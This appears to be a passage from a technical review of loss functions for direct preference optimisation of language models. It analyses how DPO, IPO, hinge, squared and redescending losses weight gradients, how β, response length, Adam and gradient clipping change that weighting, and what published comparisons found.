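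A model can leave a stalled state through the average gradient in the direction that would most reduce the severe errors, or through random variation between batches. If the average gradient is weak, because contributions cancel or the weights are too small, only the random variation is left. In a batch with B positive and B negative examples, this variation normally has a variance of order 1/B. When every example makes nearly the same contribution, the 1/B term disappears and the variance drops to order 1/B², so escape takes about B times as long. In a one-dimensional simulation, 76 per cent of runs escaped with the ordinary noise and 3 per cent with the reduced noise. A hinge loss is especially prone to this loss of noise because it gives all violating pairs equal weight. A weight that increases with the violation keeps the contributions different.

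The paper tests five losses on 16 tasks. The figures below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained directly on three tasks that involve telling apart two logical relations between sentences. They show the percentage of positive–negative pairs ordered correctly, with chance at 50%.

| Loss | ANLI | SNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 70.9 | 80.6 | 62.2 |
| Logistic | 77.8 | 91.2 | 71.1 |
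| Exponential | 79.0 | 90.1 | 75.4 |
| Squared | 84.9 | 96.8 | 86.6 |
| Squared hinge | 86.9 | 96.6 | 86.4 |

The two losses with linearly growing weights did far better than the two with constant tails. The exponential weight grows fastest, but its results on WANLI varied by about 15 points between runs, so faster growth is not always better. The squared and squared hinge losses scored almost the same, although only the squared loss pulls large margins back, which suggests that the advantage comes from the negative tail.

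This is evidence about classification, even where the classifier is built on a language model. Preference training changes the probability of whole texts, and experiments with the reference term by Chen, Malladi and colleagues showed that a model can order texts better while writing worse ones. The starting point also differs, because a DPO run begins with every margin at zero and so has no severe errors at first. On ANLI, ordinary classifier training beforehand raised the hinge result from 70.9 to 83.2 and the logistic result from 77.8 to 83.1, while the squared hinge result barely changed. The argument applies more strongly to losses without a reference model, where a gap of 100 nats gives a pair a margin of −10 from the first step.

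### Telling hard pairs from wrong labels

The right weight at a negative margin x depends on b(x), the share of the dataset's pairs at that margin that are wrongly labelled. If the researcher cannot tell correctly labelled pairs from wrongly labelled ones, and the pairs have gradients of similar size, a weight of w(x) gives a net push of (1 − 2b(x)) w(x) towards the true preferences. A weight that grows as the margin becomes more negative makes sense as long as b(x) stays low in the tail. Where b(x) is near one half, the net push is close to zero and the weight should vanish. Where b(x) is above one half, any positive weight pushes the model away from the true preferences on average.

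A simple model shows how quickly b(x) can rise. If a share ε of labels flip at random, and x is the true log-odds of the preference, the odds that a label at margin x is a flip are

ε/(1 − ε) × e^(−x).

The odds that a label is flipped rather than correct reach one to one at a margin of x = −log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is −2.9 for a flip rate ε of 5 per cent and −1.4 for 20 per cent. At a margin of −5 and a flip rate of 20 per cent, about 97 per cent of the labels are flipped, so a redescending loss should give them little weight.

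Both assumptions can fail. Early in training, x reflects how far the policy has moved more than how certain it is, so a negative margin is weak evidence that the label is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove a related limit. Even when the true log-odds d are known and flipped labels are as common as correct ones, no test based on one annotation can identify a flip with an error rate below 1/(1 + e^|d|). This bound is 20 per cent when four people in five share the preference.

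The noise may also not be random. Zhu and colleagues distinguish uniform flips from labels that are uncertain because the two responses are close in quality. In the second case, wrong labels occur mostly in pairs with small true differences. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, they contradict a reward gap of 5 only 0.7 per cent of the time, so a margin of −5 is more likely to result from a mistake by the policy than by the annotator. That favours a weight that stays constant or grows as the margin becomes more negative. The experiments with Hölder-DPO and reliability weights used uniform flips, the kind of noise for which down-weighting is best suited.

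The difference between the two sets of results fits this picture. On film reviews with clear differences in sentiment, 93 per cent of the pairs that Hölder-DPO flagged at its default setting were flips. On UltraFeedback, where many responses are close in quality, at most 50 per cent of the pairs that reliability weighting flagged were flips, though that test used a different model and flagging rule.

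A small relabelling experiment can estimate b(x), the fraction of wrong labels, directly. After a brief DPO run, careful annotators relabel about 200 pairs from the group with the most negative margins, without seeing the original labels. This gives an estimate with a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, 80 per cent of the push on those pairs remains after the right and wrong labels partly cancel, and a loss with a growing weight is worth trying. If half are wrong, it is better to use a redescending loss or remove the pairs.

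## How β, response length and the optimiser change the effective weight

A gradient step moves the parameters by ηβw(βρ) along the gradient of ρ. The coefficient β scales the whole step and also determines how far the policy has to move before the weight reaches a tail. The logistic weight falls to 0.1 at a margin of about 2.2, which corresponds to a ρ of 22 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore lets the policy move ten times as far before the weight falls to 0.1, but makes its first steps a tenth as long.

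Kruzhilov found that with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), lowering β lets the policy move further from the reference model only down to a certain value, below which the policy moves less. Practitioners usually treat β as a control on how close the policy stays to the reference model, and expect a lower β to allow more movement.

### Where training stops

Suppose training on a pair effectively ends when the coefficient on ∇ρ falls below a tolerance δ. For DPO this happens when βσ(−βρ) = δ, so the pair stops at

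ρ_stop = (1/β) log(β/δ − 1).

The coefficient starts at β/2. If β is 2δ or less, the coefficient is already within the tolerance at the first step, and the policy stays at the reference model. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. As β increases beyond 2δ, ρ_stop rises to a peak and then declines. With v = β/δ − 1, setting the derivative of ρ_stop to zero gives log v = 1 + 1/v, so v ≈ 3.59. The peak is at β ≈ 4.6δ, where the margin is 1.28 and the weight is 0.22. At much larger β, ρ_stop falls roughly like log(β/δ)/β, because the policy needs to move less to reach a saturated margin.

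Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B, training small added matrices while keeping the original parameters fixed. The data were 36,299 pairs from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. All runs used SGD with the same learning rate. The table shows results on held-out pairs at each run's best checkpoint, and its last column is β times the average ρ.

| β | KL divergence per token | Average ρ | Average margin |
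|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0.03 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 0.24 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 3.7 |

The policy moved furthest at β ≈ 0.0025 and less at smaller and larger values, as the formula predicts. The evidence for a true dead zone is weaker. Kruzhilov's fits give a δ of about 0.0006, so the dead zone should extend to β ≈ 0.0012, yet the run at β = 0.001 reached a KL divergence of 0.35 per token. The formula also predicts a ρ of 429 at β = 0.0025, which is nearly three times the observed average. Kruzhilov had to fit the height of the curve separately from its shape.

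With a fixed training length, ρ = X/β would peak at some value of β even without a tolerance. The one-pair growth formula gives X + e^X − 1 = t for the margin X after a run, where t is proportional to β². ρ grows in proportion to β while X is small, but once X is large it is close to (log t)/β, which falls as β increases. Setting the derivative of ρ with respect to β to zero gives (2 − X)(e^X − 1) = 0, so the peak is at X = 2.

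With Kruzhilov's learning-rate schedule and initial gradient size, this calculation puts the peak at β ≈ 0.012, about four times too high. It also underestimates how abruptly learning begins as β increases. The average ρ more than quadrupled between β = 0.001 and 0.002, but the one-pair formula predicts at most a doubling. Kruzhilov's δ combines the training length, the noise between batches and the decay of the learning rate, and the sweep cannot separate their effects.

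### Dividing the loss by β

Kruzhilov proposes a normalised loss that removes the outer β:

f = (1/β) log[(1 + e^(−βρ))/2].

Dividing the loss log(1 + e^(−βρ)) by β makes the weight on ∇ρ equal to σ(−βρ), which starts at 1/2 for every β. Training stops when this weight falls to δ, at ρ = (1/β) log(1/δ − 1). This stopping point decreases steadily as β grows, and there is no dead zone of β values where training never starts. Dividing by 2 inside the logarithm makes the loss zero at ρ = 0 and keeps it finite as β goes to zero.

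As β goes to 0, the loss becomes −ρ/2, and its weight is 1/2 at every margin. Apart from a factor of two, this is the unlikelihood baseline of Rafailov and colleagues. Kruzhilov's run at β = 0 was less stable than his runs at positive β, and he presents β = 0 as a limiting case rather than a default. As β goes to infinity, the loss approaches max(0, −ρ), which is Cho's hinge loss with no target margin.

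With SGD, normalised DPO at learning rate βη makes the same updates as standard DPO at learning rate η. Eight matched pairs of runs on HelpSteer3 showed no significant difference, as expected. The normalised loss is mainly useful for tuning β and the learning rate separately, and for monitoring training.

Standard DPO losses are misleading when compared across values of β, because they depend only on βρ. A policy with ρ = 100 at β = 0.01 has the same loss on a pair, 0.313, as one with ρ = 50 at β = 0.02, although it has moved twice as far. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with these two values of β, halving the learning rate for the larger one. After six epochs the validation losses were almost equal, at 0.521 and 0.522, but the KL divergences per token were 0.81 and 0.28. Judged by another Qwen model, the policy with the larger divergence won 49 per cent of its length-controlled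 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and the other won 62 per cent.

### Two ways to write the squared loss

The original IPO loss is (ρ − 1/(2β))². Its slope at ρ = 0 is −1/β, so a smaller β makes the initial slope steeper, whereas in DPO it makes it shallower. Tang and colleagues write the loss as (βρ − 1)², whose slope at ρ = 0 is −2β. At β = 0.1, the magnitude of the initial slope is 10 in the original form, 0.2 in theirs and 0.05 in DPO.

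Doubling β in Tang and colleagues' form gives both losses the same target, but part of this fifty-fold gap remains because

(2βρ − 1)² = 4β² (ρ − 1/(2β))².

At β = 0.1 the factor 4β² is 0.04, so the original form still pushes 25 times as hard.

The stopping points differ as well. The table applies the same tolerance δ to each loss.

| Loss | Coefficient on ∇ρ | Stops at ρ = | No learning if |
|---|---|---|---|
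| DPO | βσ(−βρ) | (1/β) log(β/δ − 1) | β ≤ 2δ |
| Normalised DPO | σ(−βρ) | (1/β) log(1/δ − 1) | δ ≥ 1/2 |
| Hinge | β, up to ρ = 1/β | 1/β | β ≤ δ |
| Squared, (βρ − 1)² | 2β(1 − βρ) | 1/β − δ/(2β²) | β ≤ δ/2 |
| Squared, (ρ − 1/(2β))² | 1/β − 2ρ | 1/(2β) − δ/2 | β ≥ 1/δ |

Only the original squared loss has its dead zone at large β, but in practice overshooting is the greater danger with this loss. At the start of Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs, the average gradient of ρ over a batch had a norm of about 250, and the learning rate peaked at 0.0002. To first order, one step at that rate and β = 0.1 would raise the batch's average ρ by 0.6 under DPO, by 2.5 under Tang and colleagues' squared loss, and by 125 under the original form, whose target is 5. Anyone switching from DPO to the original form with plain SGD therefore needs a much lower learning rate.

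TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models on preferences, uses the original form, according to *DPO Variants*, an unofficial guide to its losses. A 2025 version of the library's documentation, *DPO Trainer*, describes β as the reciprocal of the target gap, which is exact for Tang and colleagues' form but off by a factor of two for the original. PyTorch's *DPOLoss* and a loss module from the chip maker Cerebras both adapt TRL's code and offer an IPO option, so they probably use the original form too. A published β or learning rate for "IPO" is hard to interpret without the formula.

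### Long responses saturate first

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so small changes per token add up to a large ρ in a long response. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.05 and lowers that of every rejected token by 0.05. The table compares the logistic weight for summed log-probabilities at β = 0.1 with the weight for per-token averages at β = 2.

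| Tokens in each response | ρ, summed | Margin, summed | Weight, summed | Margin, averaged | Weight, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

The gradient of ρ is also a sum over tokens. Its squared norm grows in proportion to length if the tokens' gradients are unrelated, and with the square of length if they are aligned. Long pairs therefore dominate the early steps and then saturate first, even when the preference is no clearer than in short pairs.

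In Kruzhilov's runs, ρ varied widely within one dataset. At β = 0.0025 its median was 87, but one held-out pair in twenty exceeded about 700. Response length probably explains some of the spread, although the experiment did not isolate its effect.

Averaging over tokens removes this dependence, but it requires a different β. PyTorch suggests 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, which averages, and 0.1 to 0.5 for DPO, which sums. If both responses have 20 tokens, a β of 2 with averaging is equivalent to 0.1 with summing, and if both have 200 tokens, it is equivalent to 0.01. So although SimPO's β is larger than DPO's, it usually makes the weight fall more slowly.

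Averaging can also change the direction of the update. If the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the gradient from each rejected token counts four times as much as the gradient from each chosen token. Averaging can also change the sign of the margin. At the same lengths, if the chosen response gains 8 nats in total and the rejected one gains 4, ρ is 4, but the gains per token are 0.02 and 0.04, a difference of −0.02. No change to w alone can reproduce these effects, so comparing a summed loss with an averaged one does not isolate the gradient weight.

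The history of IPO in TRL shows how easily the choice between summing and averaging log-likelihoods gets lost. *DPO important fixes*, the release notes for version 0.7.11, announced that the developers had fixed problems with the IPO loss and now obtained consistent results. The notes do not specify the fault, but documentation from before and after the release suggests that it involved averaging. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* from just before the fix does not mention averaging in its IPO entry, while the 2025 version states that IPO averages log-likelihoods over the completion and DPO sums them. The August 2026 edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* no longer includes this remark and lists a length-normalised version of DPO as a separate option.

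The 2025 documentation attributes the averaging to the IPO paper, but the paper's formula uses the probability of a whole response, whose logarithm is a sum over tokens. At β = 0.1 the original form aims for a difference of 5, which means 5 nats for the whole pair with sums but 5 nats per token with averages. For two responses of 200 tokens, the averaged target is equivalent to a ρ of 1,000. Almost no pair would get near that target, so the weight would stay close to its initial value throughout training, and the squared loss would lose the protection against overfitting that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed it to provide.

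### What Adam cancels

Most preference training uses AdamW, the default in TRL. It combines Adam with a separate term that shrinks the parameters. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the parameter by −η m/(√v + a), where a is a small constant, usually 10^(−8). If every gradient contains a factor β, so that it equals βh, the change becomes

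−η m_h / (√v_h + a/β),

where m_h and v_h are the same averages computed from h. As long as a/β is small compared with √v_h, β has almost no effect on the step length.

Adam also cancels any factor that all pairs share for long enough, including a weight that shrinks on every pair. If a parameter's gradient keeps its sign, Adam moves the parameter by about the learning rate η per step, however small the gradient becomes. The margin can then grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps instead of logarithmically. Adam limits the change in each parameter separately, whereas gradient descent limits the length of the whole step. This helps explain Soudry and colleagues' observation that adaptive methods converge to a different separating direction.

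Adam rescales the combined gradient of a batch, so it does not change the relative weights of the pairs within it. Under the logistic loss, a pair at a margin of 0 has about 75 times the weight of a pair at a margin of 5, with or without Adam. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient by a different amount, which can change the direction of the step, but a saturated pair's contribution stays negligible next to that of an unsaturated one. The shape of the negative tail therefore matters under Adam as long as the margins in a batch differ.

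The cancellation also takes time, because with common settings v averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps. In the most saturated case in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, the average weight fell from 0.5 to 0.16 over about 1,100 updates. If such a fall were linear and nothing else changed the gradients, Adam's steps at the end would be about half their normal length, and plain SGD's would be a third.

Kruzhilov estimated how small β must be for the constant a to stop the cancellation. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, a halves the step at β ≈ 6.5 × 10^(−7) at the start of training, and this threshold falls to 4.4 × 10^(−8) by the end because the gradients grow. The usual values of β, from 0.01 to 0.2, are far above both. At those values, β mainly determines where the tails begin, so the peak in the SGD sweep is a poor guide to choosing β for AdamW. If the gradients of ρ kept their initial size, Adam could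 compensate for a shrinking logistic weight at β = 0.1 up to a margin of about 12.6.

In Kruzhilov's AdamW runs on the same model and dataset, the policy learned clearly at β = 0.001 but barely moved at 10^(−6) or below. The calculation explains only part of this result. At β = 10^(−6) it predicts first steps about 60 per cent as long as normal, which should be enough for visible learning over six epochs. This estimate may be too high because it uses the root-mean-square gradient across parameters. A few large gradients can dominate that figure, while the constant a shrinks the steps of the many parameters with smaller gradients.

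### Clipping a batch and clipping a pair

Gradient clipping scales down a batch's gradient when its norm exceeds a set limit, which caps the step that a growing weight can cause. But it scales every pair's contribution by the same factor, so their relative weights stay the same.

A batch of 16 pairs with unrelated gradients of equal size illustrates the effect of clipping. Under the exponential loss, 15 pairs at a margin of 0 each have a weight of 1, and one pair at −10 has a weight of about 22,000. If the clipping limit equals the gradient norm of a batch in which every weight is 1, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by about 0.00018. The step then has an ordinary length, but almost all of it comes from the extreme pair. If that pair has the wrong label, clipping limits the damage from that step, but the other 15 pairs still have almost no effect. Capping each pair's weight before adding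 the gradients would solve this, and would in effect replace the exponential loss with one whose weight is constant at very negative margins.

Clipping can also hide saturation under plain SGD. With the initial gradient size from the HelpSteer3 runs, a DPO batch at β = 0.1 has a gradient norm of 0.05 × 250 = 12.5. Clipping at 1 would reduce the norm to 1, and changing β or shrinking all the weights equally would not affect the step length until the unclipped norm fell below 1. If all pairs had the same margin and the gradients of ρ kept their size, this would happen at a weight of 0.04, or a margin of about 3.2. TRL logs the norm before clipping, so the logged norm can fall with the weights while the steps stay the same length.

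With common settings, Adam limits the change from a single enormous gradient after a long steady period to at most about 3.2η per parameter in that step. But the gradient's square stays in v for much longer, so later steps are smaller. A gradient 1,000 times the usual size raises √v about 32-fold, which makes later steps on ordinary gradients about 32 times smaller. √v then takes roughly 1,400 steps to fall by half. Clipping the gradient before Adam processes it largely prevents this slowdown. Without clipping, if the loss's gradient weight keeps growing as the margin becomes more negative, one badly misordered pair could stall learning on all the others for much of a short training run.

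## What comparisons of the losses found

Based on the tails, the losses should give very different results at the same β. Experiments from 2023 to 2026 suggest that tuning β, the learning rate and the stopping point separately for each loss removes most of these differences. To the extent that it does, the tails matter little in practice. However, in several of these experiments, most pairs probably stayed well short of either tail.

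### Six losses on one summarisation task

Tang and colleagues compared all six standard losses on a public dataset of summaries with human preferences. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters and used it to relabel every pair. They also used it to compare the trained policies' summaries with those of a fixed opponent that had been trained online against the preference model. The policies were much smaller, though the paper gives their size as 110 million parameters in one place and 700 million in another. For each loss, they tried a range of β values and two learning rates, trained for 20,000 steps, and evaluated the policy every 2,000 steps on 256 prompts.

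Under every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peak win rates were similar and occurred at similar KL divergences. The losses differed in which β worked best and in how far the policy moved at large β.

| Loss | Best β | KL divergence at large β |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, truncated quadratic | about 1 | lowest |
| Hinge | about 10 | intermediate |
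| Logistic, exponential, Savage | about 10 | highest |

At small β, the KL divergence hardly depended on the loss.

This supports one part of the overfitting argument, that the positive tail affects how tightly a loss constrains the policy at a given β. The exponential loss behaved like the logistic loss, which has nearly the same positive tail. Behaviour near a margin of zero cannot explain this grouping. The exponential and squared weights fall equally quickly there relative to their starting values, so the two losses would need the same β if that behaviour determined the grouping.

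The hinge loss fits less well. It has the same cut-off as the truncated quadratic loss, yet it needed the larger β and let the policy move further, possibly because the hinge weight does not shrink as ρ approaches the cut-off. At β = 10 the cut-off is at ρ = 0.1, which a single full-weight step could easily overshoot.

The similar peaks weaken the rest of the argument. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warned that DPO would overfit most when preferences are deterministic. Every preference in this dataset was deterministic if the relabelling always recorded the judge's favourite, yet DPO still did as well as IPO at its best settings. Training could also easily reach the tails, since at β = 10 the logistic weight falls to 0.1 once ρ reaches 0.22, a tiny change for a whole summary. The win rate eventually fell under the squared, truncated quadratic and hinge losses too, so a finite target margin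 did not prevent over-optimisation.

The squared and truncated quadratic losses, which differ only in the reversed weight, had the same best β and similar KL divergences, so the reversed weight made no visible difference. The logistic and exponential losses, which differ mainly at negative margins, also gave similar results. So did the Savage loss, even though its weight vanishes at very negative margins, but the judge had supplied the labels itself, so there were few wrong labels for a redescending loss to down-weight.

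With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, so the evaluation could have missed small differences between the losses. The exponential loss came out slightly ahead, but Tang and colleagues caution that this may not be statistically significant. They also drew the prompts from the training set, so the evaluation could not detect whether a policy did well on familiar prompts but badly on new ones.

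In a second experiment, the researchers trained on the original human labels and used PaLM-2, a Google language model, to judge 2,000 summaries. Almost every loss did best at a β between 0.1 and 1, and the losses again had similar peaks. The first experiment's tenfold gap in the best β did not recur. All the β values named in the paper are powers of ten, so that gap may have been a single step of the sweep.

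### Over-optimisation within one epoch

The squared loss looks better in a study with larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for 63 runs in total. Each run was one pass through 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, or about 720 updates. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own on 256 held-out prompts.

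All three losses produced the same hump as in the experiment of Tang and colleagues. The runs with the loosest constraint did best after about a quarter of the epoch, or 180 updates, and then deteriorated while the KL divergence kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the win rates followed

d (a − b log d),

a curve that other researchers had fitted to reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the shape of the curve does not identify a cause.

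DPO and SLiC performed alike. At the same β, IPO kept the policy closer to the reference model and was less prone to over-optimisation, with little or none in the largest model. This is the best evidence in favour of the squared loss, but the same β does not constrain the policy equally under each loss. Even at small margins, DPO with a given β behaves like the squared loss with half that β, so IPO should constrain the policy more before either loss reaches a tail. The study also used one learning rate for all runs. Model size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences and began to deteriorate almost immediately under all three losses.

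SLiC's result is awkward for the argument about positive tails, because its cut-off at a margin of 1 should have protected it.

The decline in the first quarter of the first epoch cannot come from repeatedly raising the margin of the same pair, because training has used each pair at most once by then. Updates on some pairs must have changed the policy's behaviour on others through shared features, such as length. Rafailov and colleagues found that the log-ratios of the smaller models followed response length more closely than those of the larger ones. A length penalty changed the curve but did not remove the hump.

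They also offer an explanation that applies to any f. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference model gives the first two equal probability, and the dataset compares those two twice, with opposite preferences. The loss doesn't depend on the third response's probability, so every policy that gives the first two equal probability has the same, minimal loss, even if it puts almost all its probability on the third. In a toy problem with one preference between two sequences, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

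The usual training statistics did not predict the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs with a positive margin was clearly related to the win rate.

### Memorised pairs and lost skills

A model can fit every training pair without harm to its performance. *Zephyr* (2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter chat model that reached perfect accuracy on its training pairs after one epoch of DPO. This did not hurt its scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversation, and the best version was trained with DPO for three epochs. Longer DPO training did lower performance when the supervised stage before it had lasted more than one epoch.

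Perfect accuracy is weak evidence of saturation, because accuracy counts a pair as correct whenever its margin is positive, and at a margin of 0.1 the logistic weight is still 0.475. The result therefore does not show that very large margins are safe. It does show that memorisation and harm can occur separately, since Zephyr's model fitted its whole training set and kept improving, while the Pythia models deteriorated before they had seen most of theirs.

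Chat benchmarks can also fail to show damage to a model's other abilities. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) first trained Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and on mathematics. They then trained it for one epoch on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, which are largely unrelated to either. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

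| | Before preference training | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64.8 | 58.9 | 58.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 17.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 |

IPO's score fell less than DPO's on HellaSwag and slightly more on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The 0.4-point gap on GSM8K is well within sampling error, since the test has 1,319 problems and each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The drops from the starting model are much larger. IPO's finite target did not prevent drops in skills that the preference data did not cover, and IPO also learned less from those data. In the mathematics experiment, it gained 1.5 points on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while DPO gained 3.9.

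The method that Jiang and colleagues propose kept most of these skills, scoring 86.1, 67.1 and 16.0 on the three tests, probably because it adds a term that continues training on the supervised data. Unlike DPO, it weights the gradient of its preference term by σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), where Δ is the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one. This weight approaches zero when Δ is large in either direction. On a pair that the starting model misranks by 10 nats, the weight begins at 0.00005. Jiang and colleagues found that this version learned more slowly than DPO, an example of the stalled learning expected from a redescending weight. They proposed starting with the logistic weight and switching later.

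### Separately tuned losses on newer models

The experiments so far used models from 2023 or earlier, with little tuning for each loss. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods more carefully, using about 651 GPU-days. The team trained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, trying at least six values of β and up to four learning rates for each method. Of the eight, DPO and IPO give the cleanest comparison of tails because both use the same ρ.

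The table shows each loss at its best settings. The summarisation score is a win rate judged by GPT-4o, the chat scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the mathematics scores are averages over six tests with automatically checked answers. The last two columns are calculated from the best β.

| Model and task | DPO score | IPO score | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO | ρ at which DPO's weight is 0.1 | IPO's target ρ |
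|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 91.2 | 91.4 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 44 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 11.4 | 11.2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 220 | 500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 26.8 | 28.2 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 730 | 500 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 30.2 | 30.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 22 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 32.8 | 32.3 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 44 | 100 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.8 for IPO's score on the 8B chat task. If DPO's score is equally uncertain, IPO's lead of 1.4 points is only about 1.2 standard errors of the difference, which chance could easily produce. On Arena-Hard the same two models scored 19.0 and 19.1, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of nearly 2 points either way. On 14B mathematics, the half-point gap in favour of DPO is about 2.4 standard errors if the four random seeds are independent. That gap may be real, but it is in the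 opposite direction to the one the overfitting argument implies.

The best β values help explain why the results are so close. Kruzhilov's furthest-moving run on Qwen3-4B had an average ρ of about 152. If the 8B chat model moved that far, DPO's weight at β = 0.003 would have fallen to 78 per cent of its starting value and IPO's at β = 0.001 to 70 per cent, so the two losses would have trained on most pairs almost identically and differed only on the extreme ones. About one pair in twenty in Kruzhilov's run exceeded a ρ of 700, where DPO's weight is 0.11 and IPO's is reversed.

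The 7B mathematics run is a better test because, at its best β values, the tails begin at much smaller values of ρ. A ρ of 22 is a modest change for a long worked solution, and IPO's target was only 10. The scores still differed by just 0.2 points.

Whether a loss depends on the difference between the two responses' scores mattered more. Four of the eight methods, including DPO and IPO, use this difference. The other four score the chosen and rejected responses in separate terms, so the two responses don't share a single weight. On the 8B chat task, the first group scored an average of 5.1 points higher than the second, while the methods within the first group differed by at most 1.4. A permutation test gave p = 0.014, the lowest value possible with eight methods split into two groups of four. The results for the 3B model were mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that separate terms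 waste some of a model's capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together.

Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test the hinge loss. The nearest recent evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, whose hinge loss matched SimPO's logistic loss at large β, where the two losses' gradient weights are nearly the same. *ConfPO* (2025) likewise reports that in the wider literature many DPO variants, including IPO and SLiC, have shown no consistent advantage over DPO. Even so, a January 2026 survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, still follows the theoretical argument, listing DPO as prone to overfitting and IPO as the regularised alternative.

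### Untuned β, early stopping and automated judges

Comparing losses at the same β can produce a difference unrelated to the tails. At small margins, DPO behaves like the original form of IPO with a β one quarter as large. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a roughly consistent pattern on a coarse grid, where DPO's best β was 2 to 10 times IPO's. Using the same β for both losses would therefore constrain IPO much more tightly than DPO. A similar effect may explain why, when Jiang and colleagues kept their settings constant across methods, DPO raised the average score on a set of benchmarks from 58.3 to 62.0 and IPO raised it only to 59.1.

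Early stopping also hides how the losses behave at extreme margins. The overfitting argument is about long training runs, but most comparisons report the best checkpoint or stop after one epoch. Tang and colleagues estimated peak performance from the 90th percentile of the win rates during training, which largely ignores a later collapse. Peak performance is the relevant measure for developers who evaluate checkpoints regularly, but for those who train for a fixed number of steps, the tighter control IPO showed in the Pythia runs may be worth more than its peak score suggests.

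The choice of judge can change the ranking. On Mistral-7B, IPO scored 1.5 points higher than SimPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 but 6.4 points lower on Arena-Hard. In Tang and colleagues' first experiment, one model supplied both the labels and the verdicts, so a policy could do well by learning that model's quirks. The mathematics tests don't use a judge, which makes the near-tie between DPO and IPO there more convincing.

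Most of the measured gaps are also smaller than the experiments could reliably detect. If two scores each have a standard error of 0.8 points, their true difference has to be about 3.2 points for a standard test to detect it four times out of five. The errors on the chat scores also leave out variation between training runs. The comparisons therefore rule out a large advantage for either DPO or IPO in the tested settings, but not an advantage of a point or two.

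These studies provide even less evidence about negative tails. None of them deliberately added wrong labels, the condition under which Hölder-DPO's redescending weight did best. The newest base models date from 2024, have at most 14 billion parameters, and are far less capable than the best models of late 2026.

A more direct test of the reversed weight would be to train models with the squared and truncated quadratic losses at the same β for several epochs, repeat the runs, and count the pairs that pass a margin of 1. The same test for the negative tail would use the logistic and exponential losses and count the pairs at very negative margins.

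## What the weight does not determine

For a given pair, all the losses compared so far move the parameters along the same vector, and the weight does not determine how much of the resulting change in margin comes from each response. The margin can widen because the chosen response gains probability or because it loses probability more slowly than the rejected response does.

### One step, two responses

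Let a = ∇log π_θ(y_w) and b = ∇log π_θ(y_l). A gradient step adds ηβw(x)(a − b) to the parameters, so to first order

change in log π_θ(y_w) = ηβw(x) (‖a‖² − a·b),

change in log π_θ(y_l) = ηβw(x) (a·b − ‖b‖²).

If w(x) is positive, the chosen response loses probability whenever a·b exceeds ‖a‖², and the rejected response gains probability whenever a·b exceeds ‖b‖². The weight scales both changes equally, so a positive weight cannot reverse either one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived these conditions in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* and called the effect gradient entanglement, because each response's change depends on the other's gradient.

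Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, one of them absent from the dataset, and the policy is a softmax over scores that are linear in two parameters.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Gradient of the log-probability | (2, 0) | (3, 2) | (−2.5, −1) |
| First-order change, divided by ηβw(x) | −2 | −7 | +4.5 |
| Probability after a step with ηβw(x) = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.70 |

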